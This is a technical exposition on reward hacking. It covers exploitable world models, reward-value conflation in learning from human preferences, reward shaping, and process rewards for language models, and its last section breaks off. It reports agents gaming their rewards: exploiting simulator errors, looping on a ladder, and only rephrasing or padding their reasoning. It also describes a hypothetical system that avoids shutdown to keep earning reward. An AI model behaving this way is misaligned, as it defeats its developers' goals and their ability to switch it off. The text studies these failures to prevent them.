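Suppose a world model ties two policies that differ in real value, but doesn't tie every policy. If the agent may use any *non-stationary* policy, meaning one that can act differently at different times in the same state, the model must also reverse the ranking of some pair. The proof mixes policies. Say the model values policies A and B at 0.50 each, while A is really worth 0.60 and B 0.50. Say it also values a policy C at 0.90, while C is really worth 0.10. An agent that chooses at random at the start, following B with 90% probability and C with 10%, has a value of 0.54 in the model and 0.46 in reality, so this mixture beats A in the model but loses to it in reality. If no policy has a higher modelled value than A, mixing A with a small probability of a policy the model values less gives a mixture that loses to B in the model but beats it in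 reality.

Many agents use stationary policies, whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. Suppose a set of these policies contains an *open set*. This means the policy set includes some policy and every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to that policy's. For example, if a thermostat may switch the heater on with probability 0.70 in some state, it may also do so with probability 0.69 or 0.71, and its probabilities in every other state can vary in the same way. Every non-trivial world model that isn't equivalent to reality is then exploitable on that policy set.

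The proof compares the gradients of real and modelled value. At each policy, the gradient is the change in action probabilities that raises value fastest. If the two gradients point in different directions, some small change raises modelled value and lowers real value, so the model ranks the policies before and after that change in the wrong order. If the gradients point the same way throughout the open set, the two rankings must agree everywhere, because value is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities and agreement between such functions in a small region extends to all policies, which makes the world model equivalent to reality.

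Restricting the agent to good policies doesn't help, because the result also holds for the set of all policies whose true value is within some fixed distance of the best, however small. It also holds for the set of nearly deterministic policies. The result assumes a finite number of states and actions.

A finite list of policies contains no open set, so a wrong world model may reverse no rankings on it. Skalse and colleagues proved that, apart from a degenerate case, every finite list has a wrong reward that reverses no rankings and is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that this guarantee doesn't extend to world models, using an example with two states and three policies. One policy earns 1 at every step, another earns 0 at every step, and the third earns 1 in the first state and 0 in the second. The agent is equally likely to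 start in either state, so the third policy ranks between the others whatever the transition function. Every world model therefore ranks the policies in the same order as reality, so no inequivalent model exists.

That example is harmless because no world model can get the ranking wrong, but it shows that the theory of reward hacking doesn't carry over. Finding a general condition for finite lists of policies remains an open problem. A finite list does keep its true order if every value error is smaller than half the smallest real gap between two policies, but a developer would have to know that gap to rely on this.

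### Turning a factual error into a wrong reward

The hospital program's score of 0.40 for treatment A could have come from a higher harm rate or from a stronger aversion to harm. Proposition 3 of *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends this to reversed rankings. Whenever a wrong transition function reverses the ranking of two policies, there is a wrong reward function that is hackable in the true world. The proof constructs one that reverses the same two policies. An agent with that reward function would make the same mistake when choosing between them, even if its predictions were perfect.

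The construction uses *visit counts*. F_T^π(s, a) is the number of times that policy π can expect to take action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The value of a policy is then the sum of reward times visit count over all states and actions. Let π be the policy that is really better and π′ the one that the world model puts ahead. The new reward is

R′(s, a) = F_T^π′(s, a) − F_T^π(s, a)

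Both visit counts come from the true transition function. The reward R′ is positive where π′ really goes more often than π, and negative where it goes less often. Under R′, the value of π′ minus the value of π is the sum of the squared differences in visit counts. This sum is positive because the two policies have different true values, so their visit counts must differ somewhere. π′ therefore has a higher value than π under R′, even though π has the higher value under the true reward.

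In the hospital example only outcomes carry a reward, so it is enough to count outcomes.

| Outcome | How often under A, in reality | How often under B | Constructed reward | Hospital's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery | 0.70 | 0.50 | +0.20 | 1 |
| No change | 0.27 | 0.50 | −0.23 | 0 |
| Severe harm | 0.03 | 0 | +0.03 | −10 |

With the constructed reward and the true harm rate, A scores 0.70 × 0.20 − 0.27 × 0.23 + 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.079, and B scores 0.50 × 0.20 − 0.50 × 0.23 = −0.015. The program again recommends A, but without any false belief about the drug. It also treats severe harm as slightly good, which was not part of the original mistake.

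A single wrong choice therefore doesn't reveal whether a false harm rate or a strange reward caused it.

The proposition is weaker than it may sound. Flipping the sign of every true reward would also reverse the ranking of the two policies, so a hackable reward exists whenever one policy is really better than another, even if the world model is perfect. The constructed reward also has to match the mistaken program's ranking of only one pair of policies. Suppose a third treatment cures 80% of patients and severely harms the other 20%, and both programs predict these rates correctly. The original program scores it at −1.2 and would never recommend it, but the constructed reward gives it 0.166, higher than A or B.

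For a one-step decision, a reward can imitate the false forecast more closely. A reward of 0.60 for giving A, 0.50 for giving B and −1.2 for giving the third treatment, regardless of what happens to the patient, reproduces every score of the mistaken program, because the false forecast is now part of the reward. This is harder for decisions with many steps, because the effect of a wrong prediction depends on what the agent does afterwards, so the reward needed to imitate it generally changes with the policy.

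Even a perfect imitation would need a different repair. It already has the true harm rate, so only a new reward can correct it.

The converse of the proposition is false, because some wrong rewards cause reversals that no factual error could cause. Suppose the two policies are "always off" and "always on". The true reward is 1 for every step with the heater off, and a wrong reward is 1 for every step with it on. The wrong reward reverses the ranking of the policies. No false belief about heating could do the same, because under the true reward "always off" gets 1 per step and "always on" gets 0, however the room behaves. A wrong transition function can change the ranking only if the reward or the policies depend on the state.

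### How large can a reversal be?

The definition so far counts even a reversal of a millionth of a point as exploitation. Results that include such tiny reversals arguably have little bearing on safety, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* concedes that small, rare reversals are unlikely to matter in practice. It therefore gives a graded definition, in which a pair of transition functions is *ε-exploitable* if π is really better than π′ by more than ε but the world model rates π′ better than π by more than ε.

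Large reversals are avoidable if the agent doesn't look too far ahead. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest share of probability that the world model misplaces after any action in any state (half of the transition error ε_T). No policy set contains a reversal larger than ε as long as the horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

For a tolerance of ε = 1 and 1% of probability misplaced, the horizon is H = (2 + √400)/2 = 11, which corresponds to a discount of 0.909. An agent with that discount can't have a reversal of more than 1 point on a scale from 0 to 11.

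If π is better than π′ by more than ε in reality but worse by more than ε in the world model, the model's value errors on the two policies must add up to more than 2ε. At least one error must then exceed ε, which the tight version of the simulation lemma rules out when the horizon is at most H.

At a tolerance of 1 the formula simplifies to H = 1 + 1/√δ, so looking ten times as far ahead requires a world model about a hundred times as accurate. A horizon of 101 requires δ = 0.0001. Beyond the safe horizon, reversals larger than ε are possible but not certain. In the theorem's worst case, the world has two actions, one safe and one that risks a permanent loss of reward, and the world model mixes them up. Less contrived errors can do much less damage, as three other world models show. Each has three states and a discount of 0.9, and each comparison covers only policies with the same action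 probabilities in every state.

| World model's ranking of the policies | δ | Largest reversal | Theoretical limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in reality | 0.14 | 0 | 5.58 |
| Completely reversed | 0.64 | 4.35 | 8.52 |
| Partly reversed | 0.81 | 0.66 | 8.79 |

The least accurate of the three has a much smaller reversal than the one above it, so δ alone doesn't predict the damage. δ is also hard to measure because it is the worst error in any state, including states that appear nowhere in the data. An agent searching for high values is likely to reach those states.

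### Agents that exploited their world models

In the best-known early case, described in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent to dodge monsters' fireballs in a video game. They first trained a world model on recordings of random play, then trained the agent entirely inside that model, giving it one point for each time step it survived. The agent learned to move in ways that kept the simulated monsters from firing at all in some runs. When a fireball did start to form, the agent could extinguish it by moving. Moving in these ways does not stop fireballs in the real game.

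Ha and Schmidhuber could make the simulation more random by raising a setting called the temperature. Runs lasted at most 2,100 steps, and a random policy survived 210 steps in the real game.

| Temperature | Average steps survived in the world model | Average steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
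| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the agent scored almost perfectly in simulation but slightly worse than random play in the real game. The policy with the best real score ranked only fourth in simulation. Each simulated score comes from a world model set to a different temperature, so this isn't strictly a reversed ranking as defined above. Added randomness helped because the agent could no longer rely on an error in the world model recurring, but too much made the simulated game harder to learn from.

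Much larger world models have the same weakness. Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, trained a humanoid robot to lift a box by its flexible handle. Their 1.4-billion-parameter world model generated video of what the robot's camera would see. They first trained it on 16.5 hours of recordings of the real robot moving about and handling objects. In one simulated run, the policy moved the robot's hand into a lifting pose and the box teleported into its grasp. In another, the hand stayed at a distance and drew the box in with what Amigo and colleagues call an "invisible force".

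A separate reward model scored each frame by whether it looked like part of a successful demonstration. A frame showing the box in the robot's hand could score highly however the box got there, so even a sound reward model would have rewarded the trick.

Amigo and colleagues used the exploit to find the error. They ran the exploiting policy on the real robot, where the box stayed put, and retrained the world model on the original recordings plus the new ones. They then trained a new policy and looked for new exploits, repeating the process for seven rounds and collecting 4.4 hours of extra data. The final policy lifted the real box in 8 of 10 attempts. A policy that imitated human demonstrations succeeded in 7, and one trained in the same world model with PPO, a standard algorithm, succeeded in 1. Videos from before and after the retraining show that the two tricks stopped working. The success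 rate is weaker evidence that correcting the world model helped, because Amigo and colleagues report no real-robot score for a policy trained in the original world model, and each round also replaced the model's reward predictor.

An exploitable world model can still be useful. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports that several robot policies partly collapsed into actions that made no sense in reality but scored well in the world model. It concludes that training in an imperfect model can improve real performance anyway, as long as false predictions don't dominate the updates that matter on real trajectories. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, calls exploitation the central risk of training robots in a world model. It recommends checking whether the model ranks policies correctly, as well as how realistic its videos look.

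### Short rollouts

One way to limit exploitation of the world model's errors is to keep imagined runs close to real data. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) start each imagined run, or *rollout*, from a state the agent has actually visited. The world model predicts a few steps, and the next rollout starts from another real state. Errors have little time to compound, and the policy can't get far into situations that exist only in the model.

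Janner and colleagues' first mathematical guarantee, taken literally, implied that the best rollout length was zero, which means not using the world model. They had assumed that the model's predictions get worse quickly as the policy moves away from the one that collected the data. When they measured this, predictions got worse more slowly for models with more training data. Under a guarantee that accounts for this, short rollouts can be better than none.

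With a short rollout, the agent relies on a learned value function to estimate most of the future reward, and that function can also be wrong. With a discount of 0.99, the value function's estimate gets 95% of its full weight after a 5-step rollout but only 8% after 256 steps. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* therefore argues for long rollouts. Its agent, NEUBAY, routinely uses rollouts of 64 to 512 steps and ends them where the world model's uncertainty gets too high. Versions of the agent with short rollouts failed because they badly overestimated value.

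### Pessimism and what it costs

Developers can also make the agent avoid situations where the world model's predictions are uncertain. They often measure uncertainty by training several copies of the model and checking where the copies' predictions disagree. A method called MOPO subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward in proportion to the disagreement, and another, MOReL, ends the rollout when the disagreement passes a threshold.

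In the example with ten new treatments and an established one worth 0.60, a penalty of one standard deviation means a new treatment must appear to be worth more than 0.70 to be chosen. The program then chooses a new treatment 21% of the time instead of 82%, so it makes far fewer bad choices. But the same penalty would often make it reject a new treatment that really is better.

The NEUBAY paper illustrates the drawback of pessimism with two slot machines. The data cover only the first, which pays out half the time. Copies of the learned model disagree about ten times as much over the second machine as over the first, so an agent heavily penalised for that disagreement never tries the second, even if it pays out every time. An agent without the penalty tries the second machine briefly and then keeps to the better one. It loses a little if the second machine is worse but gains a lot if it is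 better. Across 33 standard datasets, NEUBAY did about as well as the leading pessimistic methods. On the more realistic tasks, it was strongest where the recorded behaviour was poor. All of these tests took place in simulators, where a failed experiment harms nobody. A hospital, where a failed experiment could harm patients, may have good reason to accept the drawbacks of pessimism.

Pessimism also depends on the world model's uncertainty being high where its predictions are wrong. Amigo and colleagues found that the smaller of their two world models was "confidently wrong". The spread of its repeated predictions of the same event was only 0.275 times their error, compared with 0.665 times for the larger model. *HaWMPO* (2026) instead trains a separate detector to score imagined video for hallucination, which limits how much false transitions can change the policy. The detector is also a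 learned evaluator and can make mistakes.

### Repairing the world model

Short rollouts and pessimism don't correct the world model's errors. The humanoid team corrected some by collecting real data where the policy had found them. *WoVR* (2026) similarly refines the world model repeatedly during training as the policy changes, because a new policy takes actions that the old data cover poorly.

Real data can be expensive or dangerous to collect. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes asking people to compare the world model's imagined runs instead. Almost anyone can see that an object shouldn't pass through a wall, even though few people can demonstrate expert control of a robot.

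What an agent learns from raters depends on the question they are asked. Suppose two runs through a maze have the same start and goal, but one takes seven steps along the corridors and the other takes three because it passes through a wall. A rater asked which run does better at the task may choose the three-step run because it is shorter. A reward model trained on that answer would encourage the agent to use the false shortcut. A rater asked which run is more realistic will reject the three-step run. Both raters know that walls are solid, but only the answer about realism gives the world model a training signal based on that knowledge.

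RENEW uses the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces the reward score with the log-probability that the world model gives to a run. Suppose the model gives a step through the wall a probability of 0.6 and the realistic alternative 0.2. The formula then predicts a 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 25% chance that a rater will call the realistic step more plausible. When the rater chooses the realistic step, training raises its probability relative to the step through the wall. To reduce the number of labels needed, RENEW mostly asks raters about states where copies of the world model make different predictions.

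Bhamidipaty and colleagues trained world models of 10-by-10 mazes on 500 recorded moves per copy, then refined them with 1,600 comparisons. The naive method in the table uses the same labels but picks starting states at random.

| World model | Moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Before refinement | 87.6% |
| Naive refinement | 93.2% |
| RENEW | 97.2% |

On 20-by-20 mazes the advantage was smaller, 94.9% against 93.2%. On two tasks with continuous motion, choosing questions by disagreement did worse than choosing at random in one configuration, probably because disagreement predicted error less well there. Learning a world model from scratch also took about a million comparisons to match 1,000 recorded transitions.

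A program with access to the true maze, rather than a person, supplied all of these labels by comparing each pair of predictions with the correct next state and choosing the closer one. The results therefore show that the method can learn from error-free answers, but not how well it would work with people, who get tired and overlook things. Bhamidipaty and colleagues also measured only the accuracy and uncertainty of the refined models. They didn't test whether an agent using one of them would still plan a route through a wall.

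## How learned rewards absorb the rater's forecasts

In ordinary reward learning, unlike in RENEW, raters choose the better of two runs, and their choice may depend on what they expect to happen after the run stops. Someone watching a few moves of chess will usually prefer the clip in which their side captures the opponent's queen, because they predict that the capture will help them win. A training method that ignores this prediction will learn to reward capturing queens instead of winning.

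This is reward-value conflation, and it can mislead an agent even if the rater's forecast is correct.

### Three models of choice

To apply the Bradley-Terry formula to such comparisons, a developer has to assume what raters are scoring. A *clip*, or partial trajectory, is a sequence of states and actions s_0, a_0, s_1, …, s_T that may stop before the task is over. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) compares three ways to score a clip.

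| Model | Score of a clip | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Σ r(s_t, a_t) | Reward collected during the clip |
| Cumulative advantage | Σ [Q*(s_t, a_t) − V*(s_t)] | How far each action falls short of the best one |
| Bootstrapped return | Σ r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T) | Reward during the clip, plus what the rater expects afterwards |

The sums run over the actions in the clip. Q* and V* are values under the best possible policy. Their difference is the *advantage* of an action, which is 0 for the best action and negative for any other. The V in the bootstrapped return is the value the rater expects, which may be wrong.

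Marklund and Van Roy illustrate the models with a robot looking for treasure on a grid whose edges may or may not wrap around. In a simplified version, the grid is a row of seven cells, with the robot in cell 2 and the treasure in cell 7. Each step subtracts 1 from the robot's reward, and reaching the treasure adds 10. Clip A shows the robot moving one step left to cell 1, and clip B shows it moving two steps right to cell 4. One rater knows that the row ends at cell 1, while another wrongly believes that moving left from cell 1 takes the robot to cell 7.

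| Score | Informed rater, A | Informed rater, B | Mistaken rater, A | Mistaken rater, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Cumulative advantage | −2 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Bootstrapped return | 3 | 5 | 8 | 5 |

For example, the bootstrapped return of clip B is −2 for the two steps plus 7 for being three steps from the treasure. Partial return predicts that both raters will favour A because it is shorter, even though it takes the robot away from the treasure. Under the other two models, the informed rater picks B with 88% probability and the mistaken rater picks A with 95% probability. When every move has a predictable result, the cumulative advantage is the bootstrapped return minus the value of the starting state. Both clips start in cell 2, so these two models agree.

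Partial return is still the most common model of preferences for learning rewards, although people don't seem to follow it. Paul Christiano and colleagues, who popularised the method in 2017, already noticed that their learned rewards reflected rewards that raters anticipated. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that cumulative advantage fits a set of human choices better than partial return does, an earlier result they cite in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (2024). In a human study reported in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), changing what raters believed about an agent's abilities changed which behaviour they preferred.

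### What an agent infers from the mistaken rater

Suppose the agent knows that the row ends at cell 1, and has to work out the reward from the mistaken rater's choices.

An agent that assumes partial return attributes every choice to reward collected inside the clip. If the rater chooses by cumulative advantage, the learned reward is the rater's advantage function. It gives 0 for moving left from cell 1, which the rater thinks leads straight to the treasure, and −2 for moving right. The agent therefore goes to cell 1 and moves left into the wall forever, collecting 0 per step, because walking to the treasure from cell 2 would earn −3.

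Learning with cumulative advantage also fails, because the agent assumes that the rater knows the row ends. It can then explain why the rater likes cell 1 only by inferring a large reward at the left end.

Learning with bootstrapped return can succeed because the agent can explain the same liking by giving cell 1 a high V. This leaves r to represent the real goal, which is a small penalty per step and a large reward for the treasure. The agent then discards V, plans with r and its own correct knowledge of the row, and walks right.

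### When the forecasts are correct

A learned reward can be wrong even when the rater's beliefs are true. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies raters who forecast perfectly. It introduces the problem with Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She would make the same choice whether she likes the taste of vegetables or dislikes it and only wants to stay healthy. In the first case, her AI assistant should cook vegetables more often, but in the second it should look for healthier ice cream.

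Let r be the true reward, V* the value function under the best policy, and r̂ the learned reward. Marklund and colleagues say that r̂ *conflates* reward and value if there are numbers c > 0, k, and β between 0 and 1 (but not 0) such that

c × r̂ + k = (1 − β) × r + β × V*

The number β is the degree of conflation. At β = 0.1, the learned reward is 90% reward and 10% value, and at β = 1 it is all value. The numbers c and k only stretch and shift the scale, so they don't affect how the reward ranks policies.

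Their main example has three states. The agent maximizes its average reward per step over an unlimited time, with no discounting. V* therefore measures a state's expected total reward relative to other states, so only differences between values matter. The table sets the value of the common state to 0, the goal reward M to 100, and the probability ε of escaping from the common state to 0.01.

| State | True reward | Value | If the agent moves | If the agent stays |
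|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 1% chance of reaching the intermediate state | Remains there |
| Intermediate | −1 | 97.06 | Reaches the goal | Remains there |
| Goal | 100 | 99.03 | Returns to the common state | Returns to the common state |

The right policy is to always move. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state, and earns 100 − 1 = 99, or 0.97 per step.

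Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives the intermediate state 5 instead of −1, because reaching that state is a good sign. Under the learned reward, moving on earns an average of (5 + 100)/102, or about 1.03 per step, while staying earns 5 per step. An agent trained on this reward will stay in the intermediate state forever, where its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest average that any policy can get.

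Under the learned reward, the goal is still worth twenty times as much as the intermediate state. But the agent can spend every step in the intermediate state and at most one step in 102 at the goal, so a small error in the intermediate state's reward has a large effect.

A reward of 5 corresponds to a conflation of about 6%. With these numbers, the agent stays whenever the conflation is above about 2%.

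Theorem 1 generalises this within the three-state example. For any minimum degree of conflation, however small, if M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that is best under the learned reward has a true average reward of −1. For a minimum of 10%, the proof uses M above 900 and ε below 0.033. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, as the 2% threshold at M = 100 shows.

### How ordinary comparisons produce conflation

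Theorem 2 shows that a standard training method can produce the most extreme conflation, β = 1. Suppose each clip is a single step, both clips in a pair start from the same state, and raters choose by bootstrapped return. The starting state's reward is the same for both clips, so it cancels, and the choice depends only on the difference in value between the clips' end states.

A developer who assumes partial return looks for rewards that explain these choices. In the best fit, the difference between the two end states' rewards equals the difference between their values. If the comparisons link all the states, directly or indirectly, the learned reward equals the rater's value function plus a constant. More data doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes unlimited data.

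Theorem 3 applies this to the three-state example, with raters who know the true values. An agent trained on the result stays in the intermediate state for every ε between 0 and 1, provided that

M > (1 + ε + ε²) / (1 − ε²)

At ε = 0.01, M only has to exceed 1.01. With M = 100, the learned reward is 97.06 per step for staying and 1.92 for moving on.

Better-informed raters wouldn't prevent this, because the raters already have every fact right. The mistake is the developer's assumption about what their choices mean. In the hospital example, by contrast, using the true harm rate would have corrected the program's recommendation.

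The theorem covers only one-step clips. With longer clips, the standard method learns a mixture of reward and value instead of pure value. Marklund and colleagues expect severe misalignment then too, since Theorem 1 shows that a slight mixture can be enough to cause it.

### Where conflation does damage

Two features make the three-state example fragile, and Marklund and colleagues suggest looking for them elsewhere:

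- Some states have a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
- Other states have a high value and a reward well below average, and the agent can visit them often.

In an early case, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play Atari games using rewards learned partly from people's comparisons of short clips (*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*). In Montezuma's Revenge, the player must use a ladder to reach a key. The learned reward was high while the agent climbed the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. It could keep collecting that reward there, whereas completing the level ended the game.

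In another game, Private Eye, the agent moved left and right under a window where a suspect was hiding, without jumping up to catch him. Sometimes it jumped and missed. Marklund and colleagues think the learned reward may have credited the agent for nearly catching the suspect, which would be a different error from conflation.

Both games are examples of the pattern, but they don't show how common it is. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when they stopped collecting new comparisons. When people kept rating the agent's behaviour during training, they could mark down an agent that was stuck on a ladder. This works when raters can recognise the behaviour as unproductive, which is easy in an Atari game.

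Marklund and colleagues offer two hypothetical cases with higher stakes. An AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder might learn from professional transcripts that it is good for a patient to resist a compulsion for one minute, which in real therapy is a step towards resisting for longer. A cured patient leaves, so the AI could collect more reward by repeating the one-minute exercise forever. In the other case, people want an AI system to shut down, and it has learned a reward for steps towards shutting down. The system could then stay on to keep taking those steps.

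Theorems 1 and 3 cover only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues say that their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real learned rewards, which are unlikely to be an exact mixture of r and V*. The version that Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) published at the AAAI conference has the same theorems and no new experiments. They leave the question of how often the failure occurs in practice to future research.

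### Foresight that does no harm

Developers have long added rewards for progress on purpose, because an agent learns slowly if it is rewarded only for reaching a distant goal. This practice, called *reward shaping*, can go wrong in the same way. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for getting closer to a destination. The cyclist learned to circle the destination at varying distances, because it gained reward whenever it approached and lost none when it moved away.

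Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a solution in 1999. Give every state s a *potential* Φ(s), and replace the reward for a step from s to s′ with

r + γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Without discounting, the potential terms add up to zero around any loop. An agent that gains 5 by climbing a ladder loses 5 by climbing down, and gains nothing by staying at the top. This kind of shaping doesn't change which policies are best, whatever the potential.

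Ng and colleagues identified V* as an especially useful potential. Knox and colleagues point out that with this potential, the shaped reward is the optimal advantage function. The best action in each state earns 0 and every other action earns less, so the agent only has to look one step ahead. In the three-state example, with the average reward subtracted at every step, staying in the intermediate state earns −1 − 0.97 + 97.06 − 97.06 = −1.97, while moving on earns −1 − 0.97 + 99.03 − 97.06 = 0.

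| Reward used in training | Average for staying in the intermediate state | Average for always moving |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1 | 0.97 |
| True reward, but 5 for the intermediate state | 5 | 1.03 |
| Value | 97.06 | 1.92 |
| Optimal advantage | −1.97 | 0 |

The last two rewards both include the rater's forecasts. With a reward based on value, the agent earns reward for being in a promising state, so it can collect that reward repeatedly by staying there. Waiting there earns nothing extra if the reward is based on advantage, because advantage reflects the change in prospects.

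This may explain why reward learning often works even though its usual assumption is wrong. Knox and colleagues show that if raters choose by cumulative advantage but the developer assumes they choose by partial return, the method learns the optimal advantage function. An agent that treats this function as its reward still learns an optimal policy.

### Why approximation breaks the guarantee

That result requires the learned advantage of the best action to be exactly 0 in every state, which real training only approximates. If every learned advantage is 0.05 too high, a loop of ten best actions earns 0.5 per lap instead of 0, so without discounting an agent can collect unlimited reward by circling instead of finishing its task. If every advantage is 0.05 too low, each best action earns -0.05, and an agent facing a long task may prefer to end it early by failing.

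Comparisons between clips of equal length can't correct such a shift, because it changes both scores by the same amount, so the learned function acquires an arbitrary bias for or against finishing. Across 1,080 training runs in small grid worlds, Knox and colleagues found that whether the best available loop had a positive or negative total strongly predicted when treating the advantage as a reward would change performance.

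They reduced the problem by including clips that continue after the task has ended, with the agent staying in a final state that earns no reward. This pushed the learned advantages of the best actions closer to 0, though not all the way, and performance improved substantially. A simpler method is to skip the reinforcement learning and choose the action with the highest learned advantage in each state. This avoids the problem because adding a constant to every advantage doesn't change which action is highest.

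A program that followed the cumulative advantage model made all the choices in these experiments. The experiments show what happens if people choose this way, but human raters probably follow no single formula.

### Forecasts inside language-model rewards

Chatbot training usually avoids loops because it treats each answer as a complete episode. Knox and colleagues argue that this makes the standard method equivalent to choosing the answer with the highest learned advantage, which is the safe way to use an advantage function. The reward still contains the rater's forecast, but the agent has no intermediate state where it could wait and collect that reward again.

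The same risk arises when developers reward each step of a longer piece of reasoning. The forecasts then often come from another model, such as a process reward model trained on how often partial solutions lead to correct answers. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) trained language models on the success rate of a stronger model that takes over after each step. The trained models only rephrased the question and never solved it. A stronger model that solves a problem 95% of the time would still do so after a rephrasing, so rephrasing scores 0.95 without making any progress.

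Setlur and colleagues recommend rewarding each step for how much it changes the success rate, called its advantage, in addition to rewarding a correct final answer. A step that only rephrases then earns an advantage of 0. The success rate has to be measured with a model of suitable ability, because a model that can succeed from any step gives nearly every step an advantage of 0. With a suitable model, this method improved accuracy by more than 6% over rewarding only final answers and needed about a sixth as much training data.

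A model can also be rewarded many times for the same forecast by repeating itself. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reports that process rewards can lead a language model to repeat unnecessary steps. If each step scores 0.9, a ten-step solution earns 9 and a direct three-step solution earns 2.7. One of the paper's remedies uses the difference between neighbouring steps' scores as the reward. Most of the terms then cancel in the total, as they do in potential-based shaping, so extra steps can't raise it without limit. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites several other studies in which models padded their mathematics with correct but useless steps.

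A reward model's forecast is useful if the training method treats it as a forecast. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained reward models so that the score at every token predicts the score of the finished answer. Halfway through an answer, an ordinary reward model's scores were often little better than chance at identifying the better of two answers, but with the new method their accuracy reached 88.9% in the largest model. Nikulkov then used the same network as both the reward model and the value function in reinforcement learning, which reduced peak memory by 27% with no loss of quality. The halfway scores served only as value estimates, so the policy didn't earn them as extra reward.

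### Learning reward and value separately

To correct this, Marklund and Van Roy propose learning a reward function r and a value function V from the same choices, using the bootstrapped return. The agent then trains on r alone. Their Alignment Theorem gives conditions under which this recovers the rater's goals even if the rater has false beliefs.

It assumes that some reward function captures how the rater ranks complete futures. It also assumes that the rater judges a clip by imagining how it continues, always using the same policy and transition function, and prefers the clip whose imagined future ranks higher. In this imagined world, where a clip ends must not affect how much time the agent spends in each state in the long run.

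Under these assumptions, some pair of functions r and V reproduces all the rater's preferences between clips. In any such pair, r ranks complete futures as the rater does. This holds even if the imagined transition function is wrong, because that function changes r only by a constant and the rest of its effect goes into V.

The condition on the imagined world excludes raters who think what happens in a clip can change the future permanently, such as someone comparing a clip in which a patient dies with one in which the patient recovers for good. The theorem also requires the rater's preferences between every pair of clips, and no real dataset contains them all.

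Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on a grid of 25 cells with two simulated raters. Both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner, but one believed the robot could pass through a wall and reappear on the opposite side. The method recovered nearly the same reward function from both. Even for this simple goal, it needed about 15,000 comparisons per rater, or 600 per cell, to get the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale where rewards run from 0 to 1.

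Learning was slower when V was large compared with r, because the forecasts obscured the information about rewards. It was faster when both clips in a pair ended in the same cell. V is then the same for both and cancels, so the choice depends only on what happened during the clips.

The simulated raters chose exactly as the method assumed. Marklund and Van Roy also worked out what happens when a developer assumes the wrong model. The table shows whether the learned reward matches the rater's goals, given unlimited data and an agent that has the true transition function.

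| How the rater really chooses | Developer assumes partial return | Developer assumes cumulative advantage | Developer assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage | Only if the rater's beliefs are true | Only if the rater's beliefs are true | Only if the rater's beliefs are true |
| Bootstrapped return | Not always | Not always | Yes |

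Bootstrapped return is the safest assumption, since it does at least as well as the others in every row. It still fails for a mistaken rater who chooses by cumulative advantage, and the evidence from human choices favours cumulative advantage over partial return. That evidence doesn't settle whether people follow cumulative advantage or bootstrapped return. The two models predict identical choices when both clips start from the same state and every action has a predictable result.

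No one seems to have published a test of bootstrapped return on a language model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) compares partial return with two models that include foresight, but leaves bootstrapped return to future work. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) still describes partial return and the regret model (another name for cumulative advantage) as the two mainstream options. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025), Van Roy writes that complex tasks may need longer clips and more comparisons than people can reasonably judge.

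Ordinary chatbot data would also suit the method poorly. Two answers to the same prompt start in the same state and end in different ones. Without further constraints, a developer could explain every choice by setting r to zero and putting all the preferences into V, or by doing the reverse. V would cancel out in pairs that end in the same state, but two different answers can't do so if the state includes their text. To separate the goal from the forecast, a developer would need data on what happens after the answer, such as whether the patient who followed the advice recovered.

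## What goes wrong when the rater's beliefs are false or misread

Comparisons aren't the only evidence of what people want. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts with what someone does and asks which reward would explain it.

Most methods assume that people usually, but not always, choose the action with the highest value. The probability that a person in state s takes action a is then

P(a | s) = e^(Q(s, a)) / Σ e^(Q(s, a′))

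The sum runs over every available action a′. With two actions, this is the Bradley-Terry formula with values in place of scores. The learner looks for the reward that makes the recorded actions most probable. But Q depends on a transition function as well as a reward, and people act on what they believe their actions will do. A learner that computes Q from the real transition function will misinterpret the actions of anyone whose beliefs about their effects are false.

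### One choice, many explanations

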